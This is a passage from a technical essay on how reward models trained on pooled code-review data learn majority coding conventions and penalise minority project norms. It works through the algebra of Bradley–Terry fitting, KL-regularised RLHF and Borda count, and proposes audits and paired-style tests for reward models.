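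Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, also limited each repository to 2,000 pull requests. They trained a coding model on merged pull requests without a reward model, which raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 17.6% to 30.6%. They began with 16.4 million pull requests and applied the limit late in the process, where it removed 22% of those remaining and left about 2.0 million. The average repository in the final set has 45 pull requests, so one at the limit still has about 45 times the average influence. They also discarded pull requests that changed only documentation or mostly configuration, two places where projects write down their norms.

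Automatic checkers cause a second distortion, because the norms that a project enforces most strictly may produce no review comments. In ChromiumOS, for example, a change that throws a C++ exception normally fails to compile, so the author has to fix it before a reviewer needs to mention it. If reviewers enforced the same ban by hand, they would leave many comments about it. *Code Review Dataset* (Takizawa, 2026) contains more than 167,000 review comments from 725 popular repositories, with the code before and after each one. It leaves out comments by linters (programs that check style automatically) and other bots.

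Bots are worth leaving out because AI reviewers now write a great many comments. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot averaged 2.35 comments per pull request on 166,442 pull requests by Copilot itself and 1.49 on 21,022 by other products, or about 420,000 comments in total. If the pool included these comments, the preferences of one AI system would look like the independent views of many projects.

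Reviewers also comment on departures from a norm much more than on compliance with it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that only 39.7% of agents' pull requests in AIDev's more popular repositories drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's. The number of comments about a norm therefore depends on how often contributors break it, as well as on how much the maintainers care. If everyone who works on a billing program already lets errors stop the program, its reviewers have no reason to comment on error handling. A minority norm can draw more comments for the same reason, because newcomers bring majority habits that reviewers have to correct, as happened when newcomers took the one-`return` rule to the Linux kernel.

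Takizawa also included code that drew no comment in the same pull requests, labelling it "No issues found." The data set has more than 51,000 of these examples. But a reviewer may leave no comment because the code is good, because a checker had already caught the problems, or because the reviewer skipped that file.

Even a comment that states a local norm can lose its meaning if the data omits the code it refers to. One of Farrag's examples reads, in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function existed in a file that the pull request did not change. Takizawa keeps only about 50 lines of code around each comment. In a pair made from such an extract, the preferred version would call a function whose definition is missing, so the reward model could not learn why the call was better.

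### The audit

The first check is to count the pairs from each repository before and after every filter. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), a language filter reduced 16,762 AI-written comments from 100 repositories to 4,229 comments from 53, and 32 of the lost repositories had comments only in Korean. Filters can also make a pool more even. In *PQC-Corpus* (2026), a data set about cryptography projects, the five largest repositories hold 51.0% of all commits but 38.7% of those left after filtering.

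Many data sets record the repository's name, so the count is mostly easy. Forks need some care because they are copies that share the original repository's history. For example, *Themis-Git-Commits* lists every repository that contains a given commit, and an auditor should count that commit once. The auditor should separately list pairs that don't come from a repository, such as those with artificial bugs.

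Next, compute the effective number of repositories. If p_i is the share of pairs from repository i, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two pairs drawn at random come from the same repository. With 100 repositories of equal size, that chance is 1 in 100 and the effective number is 100. If one repository supplies half the pairs and fifty others supply 1% each, the sum is 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255, so the effective number is about 3.9, although the pool contains 51 repositories. For the AIDev pull requests, which come from 1,164 repositories, the two largest shares alone limit the effective number to 5.3 or less.

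A low effective number of repositories is a clear warning, but minority norms can still be at risk when the number is high. If, among the 100 projects that disagree about errors, the 80 that want a fallback have 475 relevant comments each and the other 20 have 100 each, the majority supplies 38,000 comments and the minority 2,000. The 80/20 split between projects becomes a 95/5 split in the data, which moves the fitted scores further towards the fallback, but the effective number of repositories is still about 88. The auditor therefore has to count each side of a disagreement separately, in both pairs and projects. A builder who knows both counts can correct the balance by reweighting.

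The same formula gives the effective number of reviewers. If one AI reviewer wrote half the comments in a pool, that number cannot exceed 4, however many repositories the comments came from.

The third step is to list the pairs whose labels conflict across projects. This involves describing each pair as an edit from one pattern to another, ignoring variable names, and looking for edits that some projects make in one direction and others in reverse. For error handling, these are changes that wrap an operation in a handler and changes that remove the handler. This step comes before removing near-duplicates, because two opposite edits contain almost the same code and a duplicate filter may keep only one of them.

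Some of these conflicts will be noise of the kind that METR found among maintainers of the same project, so the auditor should also count how often labels conflict within a single project. If conflicts are about as common within projects as between them, there is little evidence that the projects' norms differ. If they are much more common between projects, the procedure in the previous section can help establish which practices are norms.

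The list of conflicts will not include any norm that has pairs on only one side. Auditors can find those norms by sampling projects, listing the norms in their documents and configuration files, and counting the pairs that support each one. If ChromiumOS were in the sample, the count for its ban on exceptions might well be zero.

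## What one reward model learns from conflicting norms

If a pooled reward model can't see which project a pair came from, an auditor can count the pairs on each side of a disagreement and use simple algebra to calculate the scores the model will learn.

### The majority's lead

In 80 of the 100 projects from the earlier example, the norm is to use a fallback when an operation fails, and in the other 20 it is to stop the program. Suppose every project supplies the same number of pairs, each pair compares a fallback with a stop in otherwise identical code, reviewers always follow their own project's norm, and the model can fit any scores.

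Write d for the fallback's score minus the stop's. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model gives a label in favour of the fallback the probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). If a share q of the labels favour the fallback, the average penalty is

$$L(d) = -q \ln \sigma(d) - (1-q)\ln(1-\sigma(d))$$

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − q, so the penalty is lowest where σ(d) = q. Solving for d gives

$$d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

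With an 80/20 split, the fallback leads by ln 4 = 1.39. If the majority also comments more, so that the data splits 95/5, the lead is ln 19 = 2.94.

The model applies this lead in all 100 projects, including the 20 whose own labels all favoured the stop. More data of the same kind would not help, because the algebra already assumes unlimited data. The model would also appear to perform well in testing, since it would predict 80% of held-out labels correctly, the most any model could without project information.

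Real reviewers are less consistent than this. Suppose each label follows the project's norm only 90% of the time. Then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of labels favour the fallback, and its lead falls to 1.05. Noise of this kind shrinks the lead but doesn't reverse it. Separate reward models for the two groups of projects would have given the fallback +2.20 and −2.20.

### From the lead to the agent's code

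The training procedure described earlier maximises the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the policy that does this best. Fix one task and let π(y) be the probability that the agent writes code y. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

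$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(y), and absorbing everything that is the same for all y into a constant, gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

So training multiplies the starting probability of each version by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With only two versions it is easier to work with odds, because the rescaling cancels:

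$$\frac{\pi(\text{stop})}{\pi(\text{fallback})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{stop})}{\pi_0(\text{fallback})} \times \exp(-d/\beta)$$

Suppose the starting model reads the surrounding code and follows the local norm 90% of the time in every project. In the 20 projects, its odds of writing the stop are 9 to 1. With d = ln 4 and a beta of 1, training multiplies those odds by 1/4, to 2.25 to 1, so the model writes the stop 69% of the time. When beta is 0.5, the factor is 1/16 and the rate falls to 36%. When beta is 0.25, the factor is 1/256 and the rate falls to 3%. In the other 80 projects, training multiplies the 9 to 1 odds of following the local norm by 4, 16 and 256 for the same values of beta, which gives 36 to 1, 144 to 1 and 2,304 to 1.

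| Beta | Local norm followed in the 80 projects | In the 20 projects | Average over all 100 | In the 20 projects, if the data splits 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 97% | 69% | 92% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 36% | 87% | 2% |
| 0.25 | more than 99.9% | 3% | 81% | less than 0.1% |

These failures are overrides, since the agent can see the same information as before training. At a beta of 1, average compliance rises by almost two points while compliance in the 20 projects falls by 21, so a builder who tracked only the average would record an improvement. In the 20 projects, the agent writes the majority convention more than half the time when beta is below 0.63, or below 1.34 if the data splits 95/5.

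*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a formula that produces the same 69%. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means fitting a reward model to preferences and then training a policy on its scores.) At a beta of 1, a version's trained probability is its starting probability times its share of the preferences, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here, the stop gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the fallback gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and 0.18 out of 0.26 is 69%. Under this formula, a version with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, so if an agent has completely lost a minority norm, this training cannot restore it, even with a better reward model.

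The collapse at small beta is a property of the exact optimum, so more careful training would not preserve variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, and the KL penalty opposes that pressure. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* likewise finds that when the penalty is weak, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated.

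The size of the effect depends on several assumptions. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so the agent stays closer to where it started. The effect of beta also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta, so a builder can't take a beta from another company's report and look it up in the table. Finally, the calculation assumes the two versions are equal in every other respect. If one of the 20 projects tests that a missing exchange rate stops the program, the fallback fails that test, and a reward that puts working code first will protect the norm, though not norms that no test covers.

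### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the general problem. They use *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. In a pool of reviews this includes the project, and also the reviewer, the deadline and any requirement that nobody wrote down. They proved that preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, which comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. For a set of options A,

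$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

where p(a,b) is the share of feedback that prefers a to b. In other words, an option's Borda count is how often it wins on average against the options in the set.

The proof rests on the same step as the calculation of d. At the lowest penalty the slope is zero for every option's score, which means that

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r(a)-r(c)) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

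The left side is the win total that the fitted scores predict for the option, and the right side is its actual win total. Options with higher scores have higher predicted totals, so the option with more actual wins must have the higher score.

With two options, the model follows the majority because the option preferred in most of the feedback has the higher Borda count, but with three options it may not. Suppose 60 projects rank the fallback first, a stop with a message naming the missing currency second, and a stop with a bare error last. The other 40 rank the stop with a message first, the stop with a bare error second, and the fallback last.

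| Version | Wins against fallback | Against stop with message | Against bare stop | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Stop with message | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Bare stop | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The fallback beats each of the other options in 60 of 100 projects, but the stop with a message gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. The fitted scores imply that 58% of feedback favors the stop with a message over the fallback, but only 40% does.

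The fallback would win if the bare stop were left out of the pool, even though no project likes the bare stop best. A reward model's scores therefore depend on which alternatives are in the pool as well as on who reviewed them. An 80% majority is enough to ensure that its favourite scores highest among three options, but not among six. With six, the favourite can win 80% of its comparisons while a rival that beats it only 20% of the time, but always beats the other four, wins 84%.

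So the usual warning that pooled reward models favour the majority is exactly right for a choice between two practices but only roughly right otherwise. The theorem also assumes that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, that the data is unlimited, and that the model can give each option any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward models learn from sparse comparisons and have to generalise across different prompts. Review data is especially uneven, because it compares what somebody submitted with what replaced it, and experienced contributors rarely submit a version they know reviewers will reject.

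### Preferences without strengths

A preference pair records which version a reviewer liked better but not how much it mattered. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for poorer students. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it may determine whether the other users can afford to go. The feedback still splits 80/20, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less.

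The same could easily be true of error handling. Suppose the fallback benefits each of the 80 projects by 1 point and harms each of the other 20, which send invoices, by 10 points. The average benefit over all 100 is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so by that measure the fallback is the worse convention for the pool. But the labels are the same as they would be if the invoices didn't matter much, so the reward model learns the same lead of 1.39. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

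The same paper also proves that, under mild conditions, preference learning does rank options by average benefit if hidden context only adds noise to people's judgements and the noise has the same distribution for every option. Careless reviewing may well add noise of this kind, but project norms don't, because they raise reviewers' judgements of particular versions in some projects and lower them in others.

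### Can a reward model detect the disagreement?

Siththaranjan and colleagues also developed a way to find hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the model gives each option a range of possible scores. In the simpler variant this is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the penalty for a pair in which reviewers preferred a is

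$$-\ln \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second variant divides the scale of scores into steps and learns a probability for each.

The first test used artificial data. Each option was a number between 0 and 1, and below 0.8 its value to everyone was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, its value was either double the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. An option at 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, more than any option below 0.8. However, its Borda count is only 0.5, the same as that of an option at 0.4, because it loses nearly every comparison when its value is zero. The scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count instead of the average value. The distributional model gave wide ranges to the options above 0.8, whose values depend on the coin toss.

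The second test used real feedback on chatbot answers, collected by Anthropic. People had chosen the more helpful answer in half the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model's input didn't show which criterion they had used. The researchers measured the effect with r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible input explains. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness pairs, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The stepped variant gave lower figures with the same pattern (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41).

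On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness data alone scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for a model trained on harmlessness data alone and 25.1% for one trained on the pooled data. Using a score near the bottom of the stepped model's range instead of its average reduced that model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

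A builder could apply the first of these results by training a distributional model on each of several groups of projects and another on all of them together, then checking whether r² is lower in the pooled model. A drop suggests that the groups disagree about something missing from the model's input. A low r² in a single model is harder to interpret, because inconsistent reviewers also lower it.

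Review data poses another problem because most tasks have only two versions. If 80% of labels favour the fallback, the fraction inside Φ has to be 0.84, but a small gap in means with little spread fits as well as a large gap with a lot of spread. The model can separate the two cases only if it also learns from comparisons with other versions, or from similar code elsewhere. The cautious score doesn't solve the problem of minority norms either, because it would steer agents towards code that few reviewers object to, which may not be what any given project's maintainers want.

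### How much does pooling cost on average?

A different line of research compares the pooled result with the best that a single policy could have achieved. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define *distortion* as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the trained policy, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half of what was possible. They assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model with a sharpness k, where a larger k means that the user more reliably picks the better option. (They call it β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty strength here.)

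If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

This bound is 1.08 when k is 1 and 2.53 when k is 5. The cause is again that comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer an option. A small group that strongly favors an option can balance a large group that mildly dislikes it, so that every comparison comes out at 50% and the data can't identify the option with the highest average benefit. RLHF without a KL limit can do worse than this bound, but never worse than its square, which is 6.4 when k is 5.

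With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in k. Gölz and colleagues show this with three options, a, b and c. Nearly everyone likes c best, and most comparisons in the data involve c, but the starting model hardly ever writes it and the KL limit stops it from learning to. That effectively leaves a, which has a little value for the large majority, and b, which only a tiny minority likes. Both usually lose to c, but the minority picks b over c just often enough to raise b's score above a's, so the policy switches to b and nearly everyone is worse off.

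Something similar could happen with code if the pool is full of an idiom that human programmers like but the agent rarely writes. But Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, found that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch between the preference data and the starting model, not from disagreement as such. When the two match, RLHF with capped rewards has distortion within a constant factor of the best possible. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the loss remains moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A builder can reduce the mismatch by collecting feedback on code the agent wrote.

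That is reassuring about averages, but it does not protect the 20 projects. Both papers use the best *single* policy as their benchmark. If every project values its own norm equally, the best single policy in the running example always writes the fallback, so an agent that does so has a distortion of exactly 1 even though it is wrong in 20 projects out of 100. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the minority more directly, with a proof that a single reward cannot represent diverse preferences.

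Mixing the two styles doesn't solve the problem either. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) argues that a policy that always gives the same answer cannot reflect a lack of consensus. Varying the answer may be a fair response when chatbot users disagree. But a coding agent that wrote the fallback 80% of the time in every project would match the local norm in only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, compared with 80% for one that always wrote it. Mixing styles would also make each codebase inconsistent.

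A policy can serve users with conflicting preferences better when it is given information about who is asking. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally large groups that want opposite things. Any fixed policy satisfies half of the users on average, while a policy that is given the user's group can satisfy all of them. They also trained such policies on people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that ignores groups. If the information given to the policy is unrelated to what people want, though, the worst-case bound is no better than without it.

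### What if the reward model can see the repository?

Everything so far assumes that the reward model can't tell which project it is judging. A builder could show it the surrounding code, the contributor guide and perhaps a few earlier reviews, and it could learn that fallbacks are good in some projects and bad in others. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets out a framework of this kind, in which one model infers a new person's preferences from a few examples in its input. For code, the examples would be a handful of past preference pairs from the same project.

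The algebra allows this. Let x be the context and split the score into three parts:

$$r(x,a) = f(a) + g(x) + h(x,a)$$

Both versions in a pair come with the same context, so g(x) cancels when the model compares them. The first part, f, scores the code regardless of context and produces the lead of 1.39. Only h, which depends on the combination of code and context, can reverse the order in the 20 projects. Whether the model learns a useful h depends on three things.

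First, the norm has to be visible in the context. Suppose it is visible in half of the projects on each side. The reward model can then get those projects right, but the labels from the rest still split 80/20, and the lead there is still 1.39. The stop is hard to see in the context because it consists of *not* writing a handler. A file without handlers may come from a project that forbids them, or it may contain nothing that can fail. Themis models get a single file in training, and one file often won't be enough to tell which is the case.

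Second, the pool must contain enough conflicting pairs. Before training, when both versions have the same score, the average penalty on an error-handling pair is 0.69. Learning how strongly the pool favors the majority convention lowers this to 0.50, and learning the correct rule for each project would lower it to zero. On these pairs, the context therefore offers a larger reduction than the majority convention does. With a 95/5 split, the majority convention offers the larger reduction, since learning it alone lowers the penalty to 0.20. If only one pair in a thousand is about error handling, learning the local rule improves the average penalty over the whole pool by at most 0.0005, and this gain competes with those from everything else the model could be learning.

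The number of comparisons from each group also matters when a builder specifies the groups in advance. In the method of Brodkey and colleagues, a group's error depends on how many comparisons it supplies, so for the same error, a group that supplies 5% of the data needs a pool four times as large as one that supplies 20%. Adding more groups has little effect by itself. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It found that even a little information about user types helps. With full feedback from every type, such a method can learn the best policy, but not efficiently.

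However, a builder may not need many pairs about each norm. Pairs about naming, imports, tests and error handling could all teach the same rule, "Prefer the version that matches the surrounding code." A model that had learned this rule might even favor code that follows norms that never came up in training. This is probably the best hope for the approach, and large language models have an advantage because they first learn to continue code in the style of what came before.

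The third requirement is a training signal that rewards the use of context. In the 80 projects, "match the surrounding code" and "prefer the fallback" give the same answer, so four pairs in five don't favour the first rule over the second. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a broader problem with Bradley–Terry training in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. The training widens the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and a model can often do this using the responses alone. They separate the reward into a part that doesn't depend on the prompt and a part that does, and use the first to decide which training pairs to prioritise.

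Research on language models that answer questions supports the same conclusion, though it doesn't test reward models. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that context-dependent examples are rare in three common training sets, and that models seem to learn to give the user's text less weight as a result. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites evidence that training a model on questions it can answer from memory makes it rely more on memory. Examples in which the supplied text contradicts what the model remembers make it rely more on the text again. Pairs from the 20 projects have the same effect on a reward model, which is another reason not to let a quality filter remove them.

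### Will the model learn the shortcut first?

Even if all three conditions hold, the order in which the model learns things may matter. "Prefer the fallback" is a shortcut that is right 80% of the time and needs only one fact, the style of the code. The correct rule needs both the style of the code and the norm of the project. This rule is an exclusive-or (XOR), because the code is good if it uses a fallback in a fallback project or stops in a stop project, and bad otherwise.

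LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed how a small neural network learns an XOR rule when the data also contains a simple feature that usually gives the right answer. They found that the network learns this shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The parts of the network that learn the shortcut and the XOR rule grow at similar rates early on, but the shortcut part gets a far larger initial push, and once it is large it slows the growth of the other. If the minority of examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer is a small enough share of the data (the share has to shrink towards zero as the inputs get larger), the network ends up almost always right on the majority and almost always wrong on the minority, even with enough data to have learned the XOR rule without the shortcut.

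The evidence for a milder case, a steady 20% minority, is a simplified calculation and some simulations. In the calculation, the shortcut by itself settles at a lead of ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority's share. For a 20% minority the lead is 1.39, as before, because the model is in effect ignoring the project. The minority examples it still gets wrong then strengthen the XOR rule until it overtakes the shortcut. Starting from a strength of 0.01, this takes about 1.7 times as long with a 5% minority as with a 20% one, and about 5.5 times as long with a 1% minority. If a builder stops training before then, the reward model will have learned little besides the shortcut. In the simulations, networks with a large enough minority eventually learned the correct rule, but part of the network kept the shortcut.

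Code review differs from LaBonte and Muthukumar's setup in two ways. Their shortcut is a separate third feature, whereas "uses a fallback" is one of the two facts that the correct rule needs. Their network also starts from random weights, while a reward model usually starts from a language model that may already represent whether a piece of code fits its surroundings. If it does, the correct rule is not much more complicated than the shortcut, and which one the reward model learns depends on how prominent each is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a simple linear model: the shortcut dominates if its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the true feature, where α is how often the shortcut is right. A shortcut that is right 80% of the time has to be about 1.7 times as strong as the true feature to dominate,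 and one that is right 95% of the time only about 1.1 times. A fallback can be more prominent than the norm because it appears in the code that the model is scoring, while the evidence for the norm may be in other files.

Balancing the pool so that the shortcut is right only half the time is the obvious fix, but it can make things worse, as Chou and Hoang (2026) found in one case in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. As a shortcut, the models could check whether the largest number was odd or even. When the shortcut was right 50% of the time, none of 30 two-layer models learned the correct rule, compared with 13 at 70% and 23 at 90%. One-layer models with a single attention head showed the opposite trend, with the number that learned the rule falling from 10 out of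 30 to none as the shortcut became more reliable.

Their explanation is that a capable model soon gets the majority examples right, after which those examples contribute almost nothing to further learning. The minority examples then influence the weights far more than the majority examples do, by a factor of 9 to 17 in the 90% runs. If large reward models behave the same way, an uneven pool may be less of an obstacle than the shortcut argument implies.

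There are reasons to doubt that they would. Chou and Hoang's models went through their 16,384 examples up to 15,000 times, far more often than anyone is likely to go through a large pool of reviews. The labels on those examples also had no errors. In a review pool, some of the examples that a model still gets wrong after learning the majority convention reflect minority norms, and others reflect reviewers' mistakes. Giving all of them more influence would teach the model both.

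## Testing a reward model for penalties on local norms

A reward model that receives repository context could learn to use or ignore it. A team can find out which by testing the finished model, without access to its weights or training data. The test requires the same function written in two styles, and two projects with opposite norms about which to use.

### The paired-style test

The team inserts the fallback and stop versions of the earlier currency function, one at a time, at the same place in a project whose norm is to use fallbacks. It gives the reward model its usual context and records a score for each version. It then repeats the test in a project whose norm is to stop the program.

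Both versions have to pass the same tests. Otherwise, the reward model may score one higher only because it works. With error handling, the two versions behave differently when a rate is missing, so the shared tests should use only currencies that have rates. Norms about naming or comments are easier to test because both versions do the same thing.

A team could run the test as follows:

1. Pick several norms that projects disagree about. Establish each project's position with the earlier procedure for identifying norms, and leave out projects that supplied training pairs.
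2. Match the projects in twos, one from each side, with the same language and a similar purpose, so that the same function is plausible in both. Twenty matches per norm is a reasonable start.
3. Write about 20 functions per norm in both styles, run the shared tests, and have a programmer confirm that only the style differs. Add a third version of each function that contains a bug.
4. Score every version in both projects, once with the normal context and once with none.
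5. Edit one project's context so that it follows the opposite norm, and score the versions again.
6. Calculate the results for each project before averaging anything.

Step 5 is needed because real projects differ in more than the norm being tested. If most of the projects that want stops are billing programs, a reward model may respond to the word "invoice" instead of the norm. It would do well in the test but fail on a travel site that also wants stops. Editing only the contributor guide and the neighbouring functions shows which of the two the model responds to. *PairPref* (2026) uses the same idea to test whether AI assistants apply a remembered user preference in the right situations. It keeps the preference and the request fixed and changes only the situation.

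The version with a bug should score lowest in both projects. If it doesn't, the model can't reliably score the function itself, and its scores for different styles are weak evidence.

### The context effect

Write d(x) for the gap in project x, meaning the fallback's score minus the stop's score there. For a project M that follows the majority convention and a project N with the minority norm, define the context effect as

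$$C = d(M) - d(N)$$

The previous section split the score into f(a) for the code, g(x) for the context and h(x,a) for the combination. With that split,

$$d(x) = [f(\text{fallback}) - f(\text{stop})] + [h(x,\text{fallback}) - h(x,\text{stop})]$$

As before, g(x) cancels within each project. The difference in f is the same in M and N, so it cancels when we subtract one gap from the other. This leaves only h in C. A model that ignores context has no h, so its context effect is zero, however strongly it prefers fallbacks.

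A reward model can have a positive context effect and still penalize the minority project's norm. Suppose the gap is 1.4 in M and 1.2 in N. The context effect is 0.2, so the model's scores do depend on the project, but in N it still scores the fallback 1.2 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means a 77% chance that reviewers there prefer the fallback. If we train an agent that initially writes the stop 90% of the time in N, with a beta of 1, its rate falls to 73% at the optimum. With no context effect and a lead of 1.39, it fell to 69%.

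To see how large the effect would have to be, write m for the average of the two gaps, here 1.3. Then d(M) = m + C/2 and d(N) = m − C/2, and the model ranks the versions correctly in both projects only if

$$C > 2|m|$$

In the example, C would have to exceed 2.6, but it is 0.2. Another model with gaps of 0.1 and −0.1 has the same context effect and gets both projects right. A team should therefore publish both gaps along with the effect.

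Different models score on different scales, so it is useful to compare the penalty for the minority style with the penalty for the buggy version. If the bug lowers the score by 6 points, the model penalises the minority style about a fifth as much as it penalises broken code.

### Ruling out length, comments and order

The fallback version of the currency code has five lines and the stop version has one. A reward model that scores longer code higher would favour the fallback everywhere, even if it had learned nothing about error handling. This preference is part of f, so it cancels out of the context effect but remains in both gaps. The penalty on the minority project is the same whatever the cause, but a builder needs to know the cause to fix the model.

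The direction of a length bias is hard to guess. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had reward models choose between correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems. A model based on DeBERTa was right 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. An 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI had the opposite bias, and was right 56.2% of the time when the correct answer was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise.

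Comments and names can matter as much. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, made superficial changes to programming-contest solutions and asked language models whether the code was correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 80.7% of the wrong Python solutions as wrong, but only 65.3% after the researchers added a comment reading "correct code". Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 63.5% to 51.8% when random strings of letters replaced the variable names. Longer names generally made the models more lenient. These models are old and were judging correctness, but the result suggests a useful control for naming norms. A reward model that seems to prefer `loop_counter` to the Linux kernel's `i` may just be giving higher scores to longer names. The team can test this by adding a version with a meaningless 12-letter name and checking whether it also scores higher than `i`.

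To control for length and comments, the team can write each style in a short and a long form with the same share of comment lines, then check whether the reward gap between styles remains. If the forms can't be matched exactly, the team can get a rougher answer by regressing the gap on the differences in length and comment density.

Another problem is that a language model used to write the versions may tidy up other things while it changes the style. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring what reward models respond to, deals with this by rewriting twice. The language model turns the fallback into a stop, then back into a fallback. RATE compares these two rewrites and leaves out the original, so both versions show the language model's habits.

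The order of the two versions doesn't matter when a reward model scores each one separately, but it is a serious problem when a language model sees both and picks a winner, a setup many teams would be tempted to use. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured how far the order of two text summaries affects such judges. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and in 87% of those it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order for only 142 pairs, and it favored the second summary less strongly.

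Asking the judge twice, with the order of the versions swapped, corrects for position bias. If the judge adds a constant b to the log-odds of whichever version comes first, the log-odds for the fallback are d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second. Their average is d, the log-odds without the bias, and half their difference is b.

### Accuracy for each project

Most evaluations of reward models report accuracy. In the paired-style test, a model is right about a pair when it gives the higher score to the version that the project wants. Suppose a model is right on 97% of pairs in the 80 majority projects and on 12% in the other 20. With equal numbers of pairs per project, its overall accuracy is

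$$0.8 \times 97\% + 0.2 \times 12\% = 80\%$$

Two very different models would report the same figure:

| Reward model | 80 majority projects | 20 minority projects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the project | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Uses context a little | 97% | 12% | 80% |
| Makes errors at random | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last model is mediocre but fair. An agent trained on either of the other two would learn to break the norms of 20 projects. If majority projects comment more and the test set has the same 95/5 imbalance as the pool, the middle model looks excellent, because its overall accuracy rises to about 93%.

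An evaluation therefore has to report accuracy separately for each project, or at least for each side of each norm. Existing benchmarks group their results differently. The one Paul and colleagues built for Themis groups them by quality criterion and programming language.

### Counting projects, not pairs

Twenty functions tested in the same project do not give twenty independent pieces of evidence. If the model misreads that project's contributor guide, it will probably get most of them wrong together. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard correction, which is to calculate *clustered* standard errors. With s_i equal to 1 for a correct pair and 0 for an incorrect one, and s̄ for the average over all n pairs, the clustered standard error is approximately

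$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

where c runs over the projects. The inner sum adds up a project's deviations before squaring. Independent errors largely cancel in that sum, while errors that a whole project shares accumulate.

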